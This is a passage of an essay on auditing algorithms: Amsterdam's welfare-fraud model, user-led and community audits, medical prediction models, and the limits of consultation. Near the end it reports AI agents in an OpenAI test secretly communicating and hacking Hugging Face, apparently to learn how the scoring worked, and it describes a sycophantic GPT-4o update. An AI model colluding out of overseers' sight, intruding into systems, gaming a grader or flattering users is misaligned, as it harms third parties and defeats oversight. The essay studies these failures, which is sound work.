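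De Koning and some of his colleagues wanted another year or so to refine the program. In early November 2023 de Zwart formally advised the city to stop, arguing that the benefits were too uncertain to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot, and the elected city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, in addition to Deloitte's fee.

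Groot Wassink's reason was that the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the real question is how much bias is acceptable. Amsterdam's court of audit, which scrutinises the city's administration from outside, had just made a similar point when it advised the city's executive to discuss with elected councillors how much certainty to aim for. The executive agreed in its October response, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023). The court had examined three of the city's algorithms that year, but not Smart Check.

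### What the journalists could check

In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports asked the city for its code, documents and data. The journalists had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere, but Amsterdam handed over the model, the code and extensive documentation at once. European data-protection law prevented the city from releasing records of individual applicants, so the journalists wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and sent back totals for each group, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes.

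The journalists confirmed the city's main findings, including the first model's bias against migrants and the effect of reweighting. They also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, which the city's documents did not mention. Reweighting, which the city had used to correct the bias against migrants, had widened the gap for full-time parents. The city did not know this because, as a spokesperson later told the reporters, its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. The omission was surprising, since the scandal that brought down the government had been about parents and Amsterdam's own earlier fraud scorecard had used parenthood as a risk factor.

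By the standards set out earlier, this was an independent audit with a published result and generous but incomplete access. Its main weakness was that the city ran the tests. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that officials could have sent back wrong or invented figures, though it saw no sign of this and its results largely agreed with the city's internal reports. It was more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. Officials could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and the figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they supported the same conclusions.

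The journalists also published their audit late, in June 2025, about 19 months after Groot Wassink stopped the pilot. Outside scrutiny may still have had some effect before anyone published a finding, because officials knew throughout the pilot that reporters had the code, and Groot Wassink later said he would have found it hard to defend a biased algorithm against critics.

### Who found which failure

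| What they found | Failure type | Who found it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling all applicants is out of proportion to the fraud it might catch | Wrong purpose | Participation Council | March 2022 |
| Using year of birth could discriminate | Unequal error, suspected but not measured | Participation Council | March 2022 |
| The first model wrongly flagged migrants and men more often | Unequal error | City's own tests | May 2022 |
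| The reweighted model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often | Unequal error | Live pilot | 2023 |
| The program led to more investigations, when the city had promised fewer | Departure from stated rules | Live pilot, as the journalists read it | 2023 |
| The model wrongly flagged parents more often | Unequal error | Journalists | Published 2025 |

The table leaves out the three bodies that approved the project because the published accounts report no findings of this kind from them. That is evidence against relying on expert approval, but it is only weak evidence about independent testing, since none of the three is known to have tested the model.

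The Participation Council objected to the purpose of the program more than a year before the pilot. That objection would have applied even to a model that made equally few mistakes about everyone, so no bias test could have uncovered it. Further testing would not settle whether the council was right, because that depends on how one weighs privacy against preventing wrong payments.

The council's warning about discrimination is less impressive than it looks in hindsight. The council could not have known how large the bias would be or whom it would affect. It named age, but the tests found differences by nationality, sex and parenthood. The bias also changed direction between the first test and the pilot, so nobody could have predicted it from experience of the welfare office. If Çapkurt is right that some bias is always possible, a general warning of bias has a good chance of proving correct.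 Van der Vliet could fairly answer that the council did not need to know which group would suffer. She said the possibility of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" the council had opposed the pilot, and people who would be harmed if an experiment went wrong may reasonably refuse it without an estimate of the harm.

It is also unclear how much good came from leaving out age, the council's one concrete success. A model without age can still treat age groups differently if other features, such as assets or earlier claims, vary with age. Measuring the effect would require comparing versions of the model with and without age, but the results by age group that the city gave the journalists compare the model before and after reweighting. Open Research Amsterdam nonetheless says citizen participation played "a crucial role" in the program's development, and notes that the elected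 councillors who ended the project shared many of the Participation Council's concerns. By then, the city had already abolished the Participation Council. It did so in January 2024, after an evaluation found that the system was not working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check.

One case is enough to show that each method can miss what the other finds. Amsterdam's tests measured errors that the council could not see, and the council raised an objection that testing could not have produced. One case cannot show how often this happens, and the comparison was unequal because the council judged a plan, while the city tested a working model and the journalists also had results from the pilot. The case also provides no evidence about hidden or rare behaviour, or about systems that flatter people into approving of them. Amsterdam was also unusually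 willing to be examined. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to test whether its own fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency that draws on five years of real decisions, notes that independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems remain comparatively few, so there are few other cases to compare with this one.

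Unequal treatment continued after the program stopped, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that many of de Zwart's criticisms applied equally to the manual process, and that going back to it was also a decision. When they asked van der Vliet about discrimination by caseworkers, she replied that the council had always said it existed. But only the city's tests showed which groups it affected, and the city would not have run them if it had stopped when the council asked. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

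## What affected people find that outside testers miss

Amsterdam's benefit recipients objected to the whole purpose of Smart Check, but one example doesn't show that affected people generally find what experts overlook. Researchers in human-computer interaction have made that broader claim since at least 2021. They have good evidence that users notice real faults, but much less evidence that a competent outside tester, given the same system and amount of time, would have missed them.

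### Users who noticed first

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) coined the title phrase to describe how users detect and investigate a system's harmful behaviour during ordinary use. Two of their four cases concerned Twitter's picture-cropping program. In one, a researcher named Madland posted a picture of himself with a Black colleague, and Twitter's preview showed only Madland. Other users posted their own test pictures and evidence for and against racial bias. Twitter said it had tested the program for bias before using it. In the other Twitter case, the program cut two women's heads out of a picture of two women and two men. In the remaining cases, small business owners investigated whether Yelp's review filter was biased against firms that did not advertise with Yelp, and Booking.com users examined the site's ratings after noticing that they looked wrong.

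Shen and colleagues argue that users can do this without understanding the underlying software, and that they do it best in groups whose members have different experiences. But they chose cases in which users had already noticed something, so the cases cannot show how often users overlook a fault or suspect one that isn't there. Several of the people who started these investigations were also not typical users. Their wider list of cases includes Sweeney, a researcher who found an advert linking her own name to an arrest record and had the skill to test what lay behind it. Her investigation became a classic audit of Google's advertising.

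One example in the same paper comes closer to a comparison. A team building image-captioning software spent many months looking for racial and gender bias. After release, the team learned that the software labelled mosques, synagogues and other religious buildings as "churches". The team worked for the developer, so this is not evidence about independent testers. Once somebody had thought of the fault, anyone could have confirmed it by feeding in fifty photographs of mosques and counting the wrong captions. The team had not thought to look, which fits the argument by Galdon-Clavell and colleagues that auditors test only the hypotheses that occur to them.

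*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool meant to help ordinary people get from a bad experience to a claim about a whole system. The tool is for examining Perspective API, a program that labels how toxic a text is and that Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes as widely used. A participant rates a small number of comments, and IndieLabel predicts how that person would rate thousands of others, using ratings from people with similar judgments. It then shows where those predictions differ most from Perspective API's scores, and the participant investigates the differences and writes a report.

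Seventeen people without technical training used the tool. They found problems that formal audits had already reported, along with some that had received little attention. For example, Perspective missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs that the groups they target have reclaimed. This is a real result, but Lam and colleagues compared their participants with past audits rather than with experts working alongside them. Earlier auditors may have been unable to see the problem with reclaimed slurs, or they may have been testing something else. The tool also did much of an expert's work for the participants by extending a few ratings to a whole test set and pointing to likely errors.

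### Recent studies and the missing comparison

Later researchers have mostly built better tools and run more workshops. One such tool is WeAudit, a platform on which users test programs that generate images from text. According to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include a developer of WeAudit, the platform takes users through six activities, from exploring prompts to discussing and verifying what they find. The paper reports that in a field study lasting several weeks, users found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and AI practitioners thought the users' reports were good enough to act on. The practitioners' interest suggests that the reports contained information that was new to them, but it does not show what a team of experts would have found in the same weeks.

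Teachers in Hawai'i worry about chatbot failures that are hard to recognize without local knowledge. The state's public schools have had to teach Hawaiian language and culture since 1987, and many teachers now use chatbots to prepare lessons. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports on four design workshops with 22 of these teachers on O'ahu. The paper quotes ChatGPT's answer to a question about Captain Cook, which described a welcome, growing tensions and Cook's death, but left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians. The teachers asked for tools that would identify the sources behind an answer, show whether it reflected Western or Native Hawaiian accounts, and flag problems.

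A historian of the Pacific could have spotted what was missing from the answer about Cook. An outsider seems less likely to have made the teachers' request about sources. The teachers wanted to trace the genealogy of a source, meaning the people its knowledge had come from, because genealogy is central to Hawaiian cultural practice. An ordinary list of citations would not show this. The workshops therefore support the claim that local people judge answers by a different standard better than they support the claim that only local people can find bad answers. Zhao and colleagues did not ask outside experts to examine the same material, and they warn that their particular findings may not apply elsewhere.

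For *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 people on and around a Scottish university campus for workshops on search engines. Participants compared two search programs, a simple one that matches keywords and a neural one that ranks pages by meaning. For the search "famous doctor", the neural program scored perfectly on a standard measure of how highly a program ranks relevant results. Participants looking at the same results asked why the doctors were all dead, all men and mostly European.

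The participants had noticed something that the relevance score does not measure, but experts might have noticed it too. The researchers took their Wikipedia articles from a benchmark designed to test whether search programs give different social groups fair exposure. They also began each workshop with a search for "chemist" whose results lacked women and ethnic minorities, so the participants had just seen the kind of problem they went on to find.

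In the workshops' best-controlled test, participants were slow to question a planted fault. The researchers added the words "Tylenol", "relevant" and "true" to the title and summary of a biography that had nothing to do with the painkiller. In a search for "Tylenol", the biography rose from 17th place into the top five. The researchers displayed only five results to make the biography easier to spot, yet participants initially accepted the ranking as genuine and questioned the biography only after several prompts. Rezk and colleagues think the neural program's earlier good results had made people less critical. The researchers did not give experts the same task, so nobody knows whether experts would have done better.

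Park and colleagues had 71 people try to make a shopping chatbot fail, with and without help from AI agents that suggested lines of attack, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. On average, 14.2% of attacks succeeded with help and 4.0% without it, and people tried a wider range of attacks when they had help. Participants without help had therefore missed many failures they could have found. But people often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change, which is a problem if they were involved for their own judgement of what counts as harm. Like IndieLabel, the system makes lay auditors more productive by doing part of the auditing for them. The study did not compare users with experts.

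*Queering the Audits*, by Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), describes an exercise in which sixteen queer people at an AI conference split into four groups, and each group spent 30 minutes analysing one scenario. The scenarios were a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot funded by personalised adverts, a program that removes sexual images from social media, and the work of people who label hateful content to train moderation programs. All four groups traced harms to how the developers had defined the problem and collected the data.

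No group tested an actual product, so this was a structured consultation rather than an audit in the sense used here. The worksheet asked participants "Who decided this problem needs solving?", so it is less surprising that they criticized how the problem was defined. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the shared worksheet may have steered the groups towards similar answers. They also say that, without a non-participatory audit of the same systems, they cannot show that technical audits would miss these harms.

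That admission applies to much of this research. A fair comparison would give community members and outside experts the same system, access and number of hours. Judges who did not know who had reported each finding would then decide whether it was real and how serious it was. The study would also need at least two teams of each kind, because even two teams of experts would probably find somewhat different faults. A difference between community members and experts would mean little unless it were larger than the difference between teams of the same kind.

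### When insiders and outsiders judge the same material

Some researchers have compared people from an affected group with people outside it, though the outsiders are usually other lay people rather than professional auditors. The comparison closest to an audit is Google's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), in which 225 people tried to make a chatbot break rules against, among other things, hate speech and stereotypes about particular groups. Members of the targeted group judged most of the resulting conversations, and outsiders judged some of them as well.

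Insiders said the chatbot had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that chance could easily explain. Insiders more often objected when the chatbot referred to their group indirectly or praised it with a "positive" stereotype. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

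Weidinger and colleagues also compared how well members of a group and outsiders could elicit failures affecting that group. They expected members to make more realistic attacks because they would know the slurs and stereotypes aimed at them. Half the attacks on each group came from its members and half from outsiders, but the researchers found no significant difference in how often the two succeeded. In this study, affected people judged some failures differently but were not measurably better at eliciting them.

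The direction of the difference also varies by group. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 Americans rate machine-written posts about eight groups, with three insiders and three outsiders rating each post. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often than insiders did, especially posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. But for posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that insiders saw. A company therefore cannot make up for not having insiders by telling its testers to be more cautious, because caution would correct some errors and add to others.

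The 27.5% figure overstates the difference between insiders and outsiders, because small panels also disagree by chance. If every rater had an 80% chance of giving a post its usual label, the majority verdicts of two three-person panels would still differ on about 19% of posts. Suvarna and colleagues did find statistically significant differences between insiders' and outsiders' ratings, so chance doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

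Whether a post is harmful can depend more on who wrote it than on anything in the text. Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, studied posts that contain slurs against queer people. Annotators judged 15.5% of them harmful when the writer belonged to the group, and 82.4% when the writer did not. Language models wrongly flagged a very large number of the reclaimed uses as harmful. Lam and colleagues' participants had complained about the same failure in Perspective two years earlier, so this more systematic study supports what lay auditors reported.

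In these comparisons, there is usually no independent answer to whether a post is hateful. The researchers treat the insiders' view as correct, so outsiders are wrong whenever they differ. That may be the right moral choice, but it cannot show that insiders are more accurate. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) avoids this problem by having annotators guess what a writer felt and checking their guesses against the writer's own report. Annotators from the writer's own group did better than others, by a small but statistically significant margin. So insiders can be better at understanding people like themselves, at least in a task unrelated to AI failures.

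### Who speaks for a community

Affected people also disagree with one another. Weidinger and colleagues had two people rate each conversation and explain why. If their ratings were far apart, a third person from the same group read both explanations and gave a separate judgement. This preserves minority views that a simple vote would hide. In the workshop on queer harms, participants worried that a therapy chatbot would flatter vulnerable teenagers and keep them from professional help. But they also recognised that the chatbot might be worth the risk for someone who has no sympathetic therapist nearby, or for whom seeing one is dangerous. A developer could quote either of these views as the community's and leave out the other.

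People's answers also depend on whether they are judging harm to themselves or to others. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), most annotators rated AI-generated images as less harmful to themselves than to other people. The gap was about a third as large among Black annotators as among white annotators, which suggests that the two groups had different "others" in mind. A public meeting that asks whether a system is harmful will get both kinds of answer, and the minutes are unlikely to show which is which.

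Consultations often recruit people who are easy to reach. Pranav and colleagues' participants all had technical backgrounds in AI, so they were more like outside experts than the word "community" suggests. Many of Rezk and colleagues' participants were students or university staff. In Hawai'i the researchers heard from teachers but not from pupils or parents. Even Google could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as it wanted. Taking part can also be unpleasant, because raters chosen from the group under attack are asked to read abuse aimed at that group. Weidinger and colleagues gave participants rest breaks and let them opt out.

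Longer-term reporting by users has a similar problem. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) gave 26 students a browser extension for recording what they had wanted from ChatGPT and whether they got it. The students rated their conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average, but did not achieve their goal in 23.1% of them. A company that collected only the ratings would have missed much of this failure, so it is worth asking people what they were trying to do. But the students chose which conversations to submit, so the failure rate may not hold for all their ChatGPT use. Ojewale and colleagues also note that when reporting takes effort, the people who keep doing it tend to have particular motives.

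### Objections before anyone builds the system

Affected people should have the most influence over a system's purpose while it is still a plan. Objections at this stage are often to the premise itself. The group that considered the advert-funded chatbot thought it wrong to combine a confidant with a salesman. They imagined someone confessing to a gambling problem and then seeing casino promotions. Better targeting would make this worse, so the chatbot could do more harm while scoring higher on a test of how well adverts matched users' interests. In the search workshops, one participant compared filtering biased results to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

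There is less evidence that such objections change designs. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, observe that people invited to help design a system often cannot refuse it. Amsterdam, for example, dropped age from its model but went ahead with the pilot. The Hawaiian teachers shaped designs for auditing tools, but not for the chatbots they had complained about. Suvarna and colleagues trained two models on insiders' judgements, and one matched insiders' verdicts on new posts better than leading commercial systems did. This shows developers can build such judgements into a product, although the researchers chose the task and nobody asked the raters whether a machine should moderate speech at all.

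Other changes have come after release. Li and Kingsley (2023) note that user-led investigations have caused large technology companies to alter algorithms or stop using them. But by then people have already lived with the system, and they may need publicity to get a response. Consulting the right people can affect a design earlier. Park and colleagues held 15 sessions over four months with three industry practitioners before building their auditing system, and revised the division of work between people and AI as a result. Those practitioners were potential users of the product, and their advice made it more useful to them. People who would prefer that a product did not exist are in a weaker position to influence it.

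The evidence that affected people find harm in context is moderately strong. Insiders and outsiders judge the same material differently in several studies. Users have found faults that developers' own testing missed, and the reclaimed slurs turned up in both a lay audit and a later study. There is much weaker evidence that only affected people could find these harms, or that they would do so without technical help. An independent auditor could hire insiders as raters and researchers, which would bring local knowledge into the test without leaving the developer in charge of it.

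The claim that affected people can spot a system with the wrong purpose rests more on reasoning than on experiments, because error rates don't settle whether anyone should do the task at all. Affected people raised that question in Amsterdam and in the workshops, but outsiders can raise it too. Hans de Zwart, for example, objected to Smart Check on principle. Affected people add knowledge of what they stand to lose from the system, and they have a stronger claim to have their answer count. No study described here shows that consulting them stops wrongly conceived systems more often than expert review does.

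## Failures that people cannot see from their own experience

A consultation can uncover a failure only if a participant has noticed it or would recognise it when asked. People harmed by an AI system may have nothing to report because the failure shows only across many cases, because it happens rarely or out of their sight, or because the system has affected their judgement. Similar limits exist outside AI. When Indonesian villagers monitored road building, they did more to curb missing wages than missing materials.

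### Patterns that appear only across many cases

Suppose a clinic offers a visiting nurse to the patients it expects to need the most care, and its software estimates need by predicting the cost of each patient's care. Ana and Rosa have the same heart and kidney disease. Ana lives near the hospital and often sees specialists, so the software predicts that her care will cost $6,000 next year. Rosa lives two bus rides away and misses appointments, so it predicts $4,500 for her. The cut-off is $5,000, so Ana gets a nurse and has no reason to complain. The clinic tells Rosa that her expected needs fall below the cut-off, which sounds plausible because the clinic turns down most patients.

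Someone with the clinic's records could count all the seriously ill patients:

| | Near the hospital | Far from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill patients | 100 | 100 |
| Offered a nurse | 60 | 30 |
| Turned down | 40 | 70 |

Seriously ill people near the hospital are twice as likely to get a nurse. Rosa could not have worked this out from her own refusal, or even from meeting Ana, because the clinic also turned down 40 seriously ill people who live nearby. Finding the difference also requires measuring illness separately from cost, because anyone who compared patients by predicted cost would find that the software applied the same cut-off to everybody.

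In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this kind of error in a program that large American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They studied an academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

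The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate how many places Black patients had lost as a result, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until those being swapped were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

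The program predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for need, and did not use race. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute partly to unequal access to care. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so an auditor who checked only those would have passed the program, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional test of validity would have done the same. The researchers found the bias because they had diagnoses and laboratory results to compare with the scores.

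Doctors knew the patients and saw extra information from their records, yet they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illness, 26.9%. If doctors could not see the pattern one patient at a time, patients probably could not have seen it either.

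Consultation might still have given the researchers a useful clue. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, a commentary that opens with this case, Kusner and Loftus (2020) regard affected people as best placed to provide historical context. Black patients could have described how travel, work and distrust kept them away from clinics, and an attentive listener might have guessed that low spending did not mean good health. But that guess would have needed testing, because nobody could have told from patients' accounts whether the program reproduced the problem or how many people it affected.

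The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. When the two groups together changed the program to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess of chronic illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%. The hospital data are now more than ten years old, so we can infer little from the percentages about medical software in use today. But the same mechanism could recur wherever a developer trains a system on something easy to record, such as spending, instead of what the developer wants to know.

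Hospital researchers used a similar comparison and found that another program performed worse than its maker had reported. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that estimates every 15 minutes whether a hospital patient will develop sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021 by Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

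The usual measure of such a model is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The model missed 1,709 cases of sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 cases, so about 12% of its alerts were right.

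Doctors and nurses could notice the false alarms because seven of every eight alerts were wrong. Missed cases are harder to notice. A patient with sepsis would not normally know that the model had given them a low score, and a doctor who remembered one such patient could not tell whether the model missed a few cases or most of them.

Much of the gap between the two sets of figures came from how each side defined sepsis. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic relied on billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh thought this definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Anyone could have asked Epic for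 its definition, but finding out how much difference it made required a test on real patients.

Epic released a new version of its model in 2022, and it did much better when outside researchers tested it. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, which this time supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. Independent tests can confirm a developer's claims as well as refute them, and a developer is more credible once its claims have been confirmed. The alerts are still often wrong, though. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of alerts were right.

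A test result from one hospital may not hold at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the original model had produced scores from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The new version also needed a different threshold in each of the four health systems to catch the same share of cases. Hospitals may also keep using a model after a bad result. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health organisations were still using the original version.

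### Behaviour that happens rarely or out of sight

Consultation can also miss rare failures, because most people never encounter them. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 100,000 conversations, and its developer consults 1,000 users who have each had 20 conversations. There is about an 82% chance (0.99999^20,000) that none of them has seen the advice. Yet if the chatbot has ten million conversations a day, it gives the advice about 100 times a day. An outside tester who sends it 20,000 ordinary questions is no more likely to find the fault than those users are. To find it, the tester needs some idea of where to look, which may come from complaints, the developer's records or an examination of the model itself.

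Some AI behaviour never reaches users. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they needed in order to find out what the agents had done and why.

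The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and questioned nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The investigators matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and established that about 1,200 agents had communicated when OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. None of this was visible in any product the public could use.

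However, Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI understood what was happening. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that OpenAI took at least a week to realise this, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

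Finding out why the agents had done it required access to OpenAI's records. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and The Decoder described the agents' goal as stealing the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. This difference matters for preventing a repeat, because guarding the solutions would not remove that motive.

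The investigators also had to check whether they had all the relevant records. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limitations of this set, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, including some that were already in the first set. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one, and estimated that their collection included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. The extra records led them to revise and expand their report considerably.

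Even so, they depended on OpenAI for nearly everything. They could not run the research model or search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine, which excluded earlier unauthorised communication during training and a later intrusion into its infrastructure. The agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

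The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to other AI agents, which made errors that went unnoticed for some time. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that some of them had lied. An affected person would therefore have to trust OpenAI's records, the AI agents that analyzed them, and the investigators. This is still better evidence than OpenAI's account alone, because the investigators tested the records and published the weaknesses they found. But they were explaining an incident that was already known, and their success does not show that an outside test would have caught it beforehand.

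### Harm that people rate highly

Some AI systems harm people in ways that make those people like the systems more. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examines how sycophantic replies affect people in conflict with someone else. On the study's rating scales, these replies increased people's confidence that they were right by 1.08 points and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.53. They also increased people's ratings of the chatbot's replies by 0.38 points, their trust in its performance by 0.29 and their intention to use it again by 0.51.

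A consultation that asked these people what they thought of the chatbot would have favoured the version that made reconciliation less likely. Someone who has had only the flattering reply cannot tell how they would have felt after a franker one. The effect on people's confidence that they were right was stronger among those who viewed AI more favourably, so a developer that consults its keenest users may be asking the people whose judgement flattery distorts most. The other person in the quarrel is also affected, and probably does not know that a chatbot played any part.

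OpenAI released a sycophantic model after paying too much attention to this kind of approval. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users and also encouraged doubts, anger and impulsive actions. The company's earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

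*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before its release. OpenAI released the update anyway because real users had rated it well in a trial comparing versions. OpenAI consulted users only in the narrowest sense, by counting their approval, and gave that more weight than the better judgement of a few testers.

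OpenAI's own tests before the release had also missed the problem, and nobody had told the testers to look for sycophancy. Users then complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The case therefore does not simply show that the experts were right and the users were wrong. The complaints may have revealed what thumbs-up ratings missed because a thumbs-up rates a single reply, whereas the people who complained had seen how the model behaved over many conversations and could compare it with the version they were used to. OpenAI promised to let more users test models before release and to run more evaluations. More user testing would help if the company asked people what they had noticed, but collecting more thumbs-up ratings would repeat the mistake.

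Other ratings may be unreliable because the raters have no settled opinion. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) criticises how developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they prefer. The method assumes that a rating expresses a preference. Survey researchers have had reason to doubt this since at least 1964, when Converse found that people asked the same political questions months apart gave close to random answers on some issues.

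Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish people who have no opinion but answer anyway from people who form one on the spot. The second group may care about the question, but their answer depends on its wording. For example, people choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive an operation than when told that 10% die. Other raters have firm opinions but are judging different things. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting, so averaging their scores measures neither.

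The researchers looked for inconsistent raters in two existing collections of ratings. When they removed the most inconsistent ones, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

The first of these figures does not prove that the remaining raters were right. If six people call an answer harmful and five do not, removing any two of the six reverses the verdict, however thoughtful they were. It matters more that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, because collecting more ratings does not cancel that kind of error. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people can often tell a clearly better answer from a worse one, but they expect more trouble with unfamiliar or contested questions of value. Developers most need the public's views on those same questions.

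An independent test has the same weakness if it relies on people's ratings. A tester can reduce it by asking the same question twice, with different wording or the answers in a different order, and checking whether people's views change. This would not be enough to detect the harm from flattery, because people may consistently prefer a chatbot that misleads them. The tester would have to measure something other than approval, such as whether people given different versions of the chatbot later made up with the person they had quarrelled with.

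### When affected people do the checking themselves

The strongest reply is that affected people can investigate as well as give opinions. If a failure shows only across many cases, they can collect those cases. A courier whose pay drops one week cannot tell whether the company changed its formula or assigned shorter trips. But a thousand couriers who pool their receipts can compare pay for trips of the same length before and after the suspected change.

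Workers who shopped and delivered for the American company Shipt pooled their pay records to check a change in how it paid them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) uses drivers' data to study Uber's pay and pricing over time. A company that consulted the same workers might learn that they felt underpaid, and could then dispute the feeling or promise to consider it. A worker-led audit instead uses records of real jobs to establish what the company paid, and the company does not choose the question, the records or what the workers publish. The audit is therefore independent verification in the sense used here, even though the affected people carry it out.

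Affected people can provide better evidence because they are close to the system. Diakopoulos argues that data donated by real users of an online feed are stronger evidence of what people experience than data from simulated users. Workers can also supply records that outsiders would struggle to get, as in the community audits Galdon-Clavell and colleagues describe. They will often need a researcher to analyse the records, but they can choose which one.

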